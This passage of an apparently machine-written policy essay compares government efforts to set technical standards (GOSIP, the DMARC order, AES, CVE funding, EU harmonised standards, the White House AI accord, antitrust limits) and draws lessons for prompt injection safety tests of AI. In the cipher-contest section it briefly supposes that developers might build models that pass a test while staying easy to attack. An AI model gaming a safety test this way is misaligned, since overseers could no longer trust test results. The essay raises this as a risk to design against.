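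A panel of nine federal staff reviewed the policy and concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs, according to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994). The panel advised agencies to consider which systems they had to connect to, what they already owned, the cost and the products available. NIST dropped the requirement in 1995. Buying equipment that supports a standard does not add to the standard's network of users if the equipment goes unused.

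### The DMARC order

The US government did much better with email. Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of a message, so a criminal can pose as the tax office. Two older standards help receiving mail servers check for this. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM lets the owner sign each message. With DMARC, the owner also posts a short record in the Domain Name System that tells receiving servers what to do with messages that fail the checks. "None" gives no instruction, "quarantine" sends them to the junk folder, and "reject" blocks them. The owner can also ask for reports on who is sending mail in its name.

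A domain can adopt DMARC alone, but *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) put adoption at only 4.6% and argued that outside incentives were needed to reach critical mass. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supplied such an incentive by ordering civilian federal agencies to adopt DMARC. The order, CISA's *BOD 18-01*, gave agencies 30 days to submit a plan, 90 days to post a record with any setting, and a year to reach "reject". Agencies had to report progress every month, and DHS checked by scanning their domains' public DMARC records.

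Several organisations counted the results. MeriTalk (2018) reported figures from DHS and the email security company Valimail. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) gives a count by Agari, another email security company. The last row comes from GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), an audit by the US government's watchdog.

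| Date | Federal domains with a DMARC record | Federal domains set to "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 18% (Agari) to 20% (DHS) | Under 10% (Agari); 4% properly enforced (Valimail) |
| Summer 2018 | 87% (DHS) | About 31% protected (Valimail) |
| October 15, 2018 | 85% (Agari) | 74% (Agari) |
| May 2019 | 99% (GAO) | 92% (GAO) |

The counts cover different lists of domains, which probably explains the apparent dip in 2018. The rise is far too large for that to matter, but DMARC was spreading elsewhere too, so the order may not explain all of it. Domains that the order did not fully cover provide a rough comparison. It exempted some systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In Agari's table, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 64 domains, none of them set to "reject". Excluding those four raises the government-wide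 figure from 74% to 79%. However, secretive agencies may differ in other ways, and some of their domains may never send email.

Private companies also lagged. In 2018, 67% of the Fortune 500 had no DMARC policy, according to MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC*. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) estimates that about 12% of government domains in Chile, where the advice is voluntary, have adopted DMARC, against over 95% in the comparison countries with mandates. The Chilean figure is a rough estimate from a vendor's study.

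Full compliance was much rarer. The order also covered web security and old encryption methods, and by May 2019 only 7% of the 83 agencies that GAO analysed met every requirement on every domain. More than 50 agencies could not fully comply because their email suppliers did not let them switch off one outdated cipher, and DHS had to grant a temporary exception seven months after the deadline.

The DMARC order had several advantages over GOSIP. It required agencies to change a setting on systems they already ran, so they could not comply by buying products they never used. DHS could check from outside whether they had made the change. Setting a domain to "reject" also protected it immediately wherever the receiving server checked DMARC, whereas an OSI network needed other OSI networks to communicate with.

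### Google's and Yahoo's rules

Private gatekeepers can do something similar on a larger scale. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced in October 2023 that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them from February 2024. Yahoo backed the same rules. Google had begun requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022, and Gmail users had since received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages.

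Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains newly adopted email authentication or DMARC in the first 60 days of 2024. It also cites Google's figures showing that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a drop of 65%. Valimail sells help with DMARC and Google was judging its own rule, so neither is neutral, but the federal order had covered far fewer domains, little more than a thousand.

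Google asked less of email senders than DHS asked of federal agencies. Its 2024 guidance accepted a DMARC policy of "none", which does not ask receiving servers to block forged mail. Google also phased the rules in. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, stricter enforcement, including permanent rejection of some mail, began in November 2025. Browser makers did the same with HTTPS, waiting until few sites would be affected before penalizing those that had not switched. DHS could require "reject" within a year because agencies could not choose another regulator, whereas a sender whose mail Gmail blocked too soon would complain to Gmail's users.

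### Buying AI

A procurement clause could require AI suppliers to post a completed safety-test record, in a common format, for each model version at a fixed web address before the agency pays. The purchasing office could then fetch every record automatically and list the empty fields, much as DHS scanned domains. Requiring suppliers only to "support" the format would repeat GOSIP's mistake, because a supplier could write the software and never publish a record with it.

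The deadlines could also be staged. The first could require any valid record, even one with little detail, and the next could require the record to include the number of attempts and which safeguards were left on. Agencies that buy models through a cloud company may have the same problem they had with email suppliers, so the rule should require the reseller to pass on the record.

Two differences limit how far governments can repeat what DHS did with DMARC, the email authentication standard. First, a scan shows whether a domain is set to "reject", the setting that protects it from spoofing, but a complete record of an AI safety test may describe a weak test. Second, DHS could order federal agencies to comply, but an AI developer that earns little from the government can decline the contract.

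### A contest to choose a cipher

NIST has also chosen standards by open competition. By the 1990s the US government's main cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), needed replacing. IBM had designed it in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, which left a lasting suspicion of tampering. Its keys were also too short. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

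NIST started looking for a successor to the Data Encryption Standard in January 1997. It first published its requirements for comment. Entrants had to publish their designs in full and agree to let everyone use the winner without royalties. Fifteen designs qualified in August 1998, and NIST invited the world's cryptographers, including the entrants, to break them. They broke one, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five a year later and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

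AES now protects most Wi-Fi networks and web traffic. Federal agencies needed an approved cipher, which gave it a first market. Foreign companies had no obligation to use it, but they had good reason to trust it because NIST chose it through an open contest in which each entrant had a motive to find flaws in the others. For Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, NIST instead relied on the expertise of the NSA, which also supplied the constants its security depended on. Public attempts to break candidates proved useful again in a later NIST contest, for ciphers that resist quantum computers. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

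A contest for a prompt injection test could work similarly. Entrants would submit tests, and rivals would try to build models that pass them while staying easy to attack. Judging would be harder than it was for AES, because people can disagree about whether a test measures the right thing, while a cipher fails when someone reads the secret message. The AES contest also took almost five years, and a fixed list of attacks would be out of date long before then. NIST could hold a contest for the test procedure, such as how the attacker adapts and what counts as a success, and leave the attacks to regular updates.

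### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's current effort on AI agents is much looser. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative to help agents work securely and with one another. According to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST plans to support industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies, help communities maintain open-source protocols, and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by March 9 and on how agents should identify themselves by April 2, and scheduled listening sessions on particular industries from April.

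This is a sensible division of labour for connecting agents to tools, where MCP spread without help. NIST's time is better spent on security, which companies have less reason to settle themselves. But the announcement names no protocol, test or deadline, so, unlike with AES, there is nothing yet to measure. One of its stated aims is "cementing U.S. dominance" in AI, which might make other governments warier of the results, a concern AES did not raise because its designers were Belgian.

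### Paying for upkeep

Standards also need money after they succeed. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly known software flaw a number that security scanners, software makers and hospital IT departments can all use to identify it. The nonprofit MITRE has run the list since 1999 with money from the US government. Anyone can use it for free, so no user has much reason to pay for it.

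In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE program, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, was about to lapse. The Record (2025) reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used an option to extend the $57.8 million contract for 11 months. The uncertainty lasted about a day, but it prompted competitors to emerge. The Stack reported that a CVE board member announced a nonprofit CVE Foundation to take over the work. Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised system called GCVE. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* also describes a European vulnerability database run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

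ENISA was working on its database before the scare, so the lapse did not create all three. They are also not quite forks, because GCVE reserves part of its numbering for existing CVE entries and ENISA's database refers to them. A split could still develop if the lists began to number new flaws separately. A hospital might then repair one flaw twice and overlook another that it thought it had already fixed.

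Funding for the CVE program now looks safer. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated their contract to remove its looming expiry and that, according to sources, CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. But the workload has grown, partly because AI finds flaws faster. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026, with 96,000 forecast for the year. CISA has proposed changes to how the list is governed and what each entry contains.

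A planned amendment to Congress's annual defence bill would go further and write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials replied that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. A law would make the funding harder to drop by accident, but it would also make the vulnerability list harder to change in a year when the number of entries is straining it.

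Shared AI safety tests will run into the same funding trouble as the CVE vulnerability database, and sooner, because someone has to keep writing new attacks. Every Eval Ever, a shared archive of evaluation results, depends on volunteers, who may move on. A government could fund a shared archive or test set at modest cost, but CVE's funding scare is a reason to use multi-year contracts and involve more than one country. Having several funders would also make it harder for any one of them to steer the contents.

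### Legal credit in US states

Some US states reward companies for following a framework without requiring them to. Ohio began doing this for cybersecurity in 2018. A company there that suffers a data breach has a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

Texas applied the idea to AI in a law that took effect in January 2026. The law gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed the act's start date in 2025.

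The reward costs the state nothing and leaves companies free to do something else. It works less well when the framework has no pass mark. NIST's framework calls for companies to map, measure and manage their risks, but it sets no limit on how many prompt injection tests a model may fail, so lawyers could disagree at length over whether a company "substantially complies" with it. The Texas law is also too new to know how the state's attorney general, who enforces it, will interpret the clause.

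The Texas law rewards following the most recent version of NIST's profile, so it stays current when the profile changes. The drawback is that whoever edits the profile can change what the law rewards without a vote in the legislature, which makes the profile a more attractive target for capture.

### Harmonised standards in the EU

In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers unless a regulator shows otherwise. This protects the company more than a defence would. For some biometric systems, following harmonised standards also lets a company assess itself instead of bringing in an outside body, which can save months and gives companies a substantial incentive to adopt the standards.

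EN 18286, whose reference appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, is the first standard to carry this presumption for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers the quality management system the AI Act requires, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its product. A developer that follows it still has to show in other ways that its product is accurate, secure and open to human oversight.

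The Official Journal cites a dated edition of a standard. If CEN and CENELEC improve EN 18286 in 2029, the new text will carry no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes its reference. This lets EU officials control which edition has legal force, but companies may follow an outdated edition because it is legally safer.

Giving a private standard legal force also raises the question of who may read it. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required disclosure of four harmonised standards on toys, because such standards form part of EU law. Such disclosure could reduce the income of standards bodies, which comes partly from selling standards.

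Under the AI Act, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following these specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, and a company that doesn't follow them has to justify its alternative. This power gives a slow committee a reason to work faster, provided the Commission could write a good text, but it asked for standards largely because industry had the expertise.

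### Moving the deadline

With most of JTC 21's standards still unfinished, EU legislators passed Regulation 2026/1744, which delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, by 16 months to December 2, 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the duties did not change, and that the rule requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on time in August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline gives 2028 as the year when the whole act applies.

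The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules should start only after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. The fixed date is better because a committee member who dislikes the law would otherwise gain from each month of delay, and consensus rules give that member many chances to cause it. With a fixed date, a company that stalls the standard will have to comply with the law without a standard to follow.

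Delay was probably still the least bad choice. Without it, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and those that had invested early in a good guess could have lost the money. But committees also learn from a postponement that deadlines can move. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of connected products, has a similar gap. It came into force in December 2024, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first supporting standard to November 18, 2026.

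### Promises to the White House

The US government has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. By July, officials were negotiating voluntary standards for releasing those models, which would reportedly include benchmarks and timelines (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

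The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor who starts in January will have to use the company's own rules or another framework, and may keep using it. An auditor chosen and paid by the company also has the same incentives that made audit reports in Gujarat unreliable. The government could reduce both problems by having the January standards name a shared test record and require auditors to rerun a sample of results.

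Earlier voluntary commitments give some idea of what to expect. Seven companies made them to the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially about security, so the scores are a lower bound on effort but a fair measure of what outsiders could verify.

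The Accord sets dates, which the 2023 commitments mostly lacked. Its signatories have some reason to keep their word because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did when TRUSTe skipped its yearly rechecks. The government also has more forceful tools. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and an analysis in Lawfare (October 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice.

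### Antitrust limits

When competitors write a standard together, they are making an agreement that antitrust law covers. Courts usually accept such agreements if the process is fair. In 1980 a plastics company asked the US National Fire Protection Association to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable. A company that packed an AI safety committee to win a vote, as Microsoft's partners did in Sweden, would face the same risk in the United States.

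A particular danger of safety agreements is that the minimum becomes a maximum. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers could probably agree on a common prompt injection test without breaking competition law, but they would repeat the carmakers' offence if they agreed that none of them would do better than a 1% failure rate.

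Agreements to slow AI development are harder to classify under antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026) also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Stating the same opinion in public is weak evidence of an agreement, but the case could still make company lawyers nervous about sending engineers to a joint meeting.

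Government encouragement does not by itself protect companies from antitrust liability. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of their scheme to prop up prices, but the Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. Companies that coordinate under the White House Accord should therefore not assume that it protects them. A 2004 law limits the antitrust damages that standards bodies can face, but it does not cover the companies that take part.

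Official antitrust guidance may be enough to let companies cooperate on most safety work. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law if properly designed. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed such guidance. A statement on AI could list what is legally safe, such as common test formats, shared attacks and joint reports of flaws, and what is not, such as agreed prices or release dates. An exemption would be necessary only for a joint pause, and a broad exemption could protect a cartel.

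### Acting early or late

Governments have the most influence over a standard early on, when they know the least about it. In Brian Arthur's model, two formats compete, and every new user chooses the leader once it is four users ahead. If nobody has chosen yet, four government purchases settle the contest for either format, and a government that cannot tell which is better has an even chance of picking the worse one. If the worse format is 20 users ahead, the government needs 17 purchases to reopen the contest and 24 to win it for the better one. Paul David, who wrote the history of QWERTY, called governments that act early with little knowledge "blind giants". He suggested that a government acting early might do better to support the format that is behind, which keeps the contest open until people have learned more.

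| Government action | State of the standard at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GOSIP, 1990 | Few OSI products; TCP/IP already common | Requirement dropped after five years |
| AES, 1997 | Old cipher failing; no agreed successor | Worldwide use |
| DMARC order, 2017 | Finished, with working software and large mail providers checking it | 92% of federal domains at "reject" in 19 months |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Most supporting standards unwritten | High-risk rules postponed by 12 to 16 months |

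The four cases in the table are too few to prove a rule, and I would not read them as a simple argument for waiting. GOSIP failed as much because it was late for TCP/IP as because it was early for OSI. NIST began the AES contest before any successor to DES existed, but it committed itself only to the requirements and chose a design after just over two years of attacks on the candidates. The DMARC order came late, and it worked partly because other people had already found the standard's faults.

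Whether governments should require a standard now or wait depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A poor record format is fairly easy to correct, because a converter can translate old records as long as they contain the right facts. Governments could therefore ask for a common record of safety tests soon, even if the first version is clumsy. Putting a poor test into law is much more dangerous, because developers would train their models to pass it, buyers would trust the scores, and the laboratories that did well on it would defend it. For tests, the case is stronger for waiting, or at least for a requirement that expires on a set date unless renewed.

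Waiting, however, makes it harder to switch to a common test later, because each laboratory is building its own tests and its customers are getting used to them. By the time a government is sure which prompt injection test is best, the largest developers may each have a few years of results that they would lose by switching. A government can reduce this problem now by asking developers to keep full logs of their tests, so that someone can rescore old results when a better method arrives.
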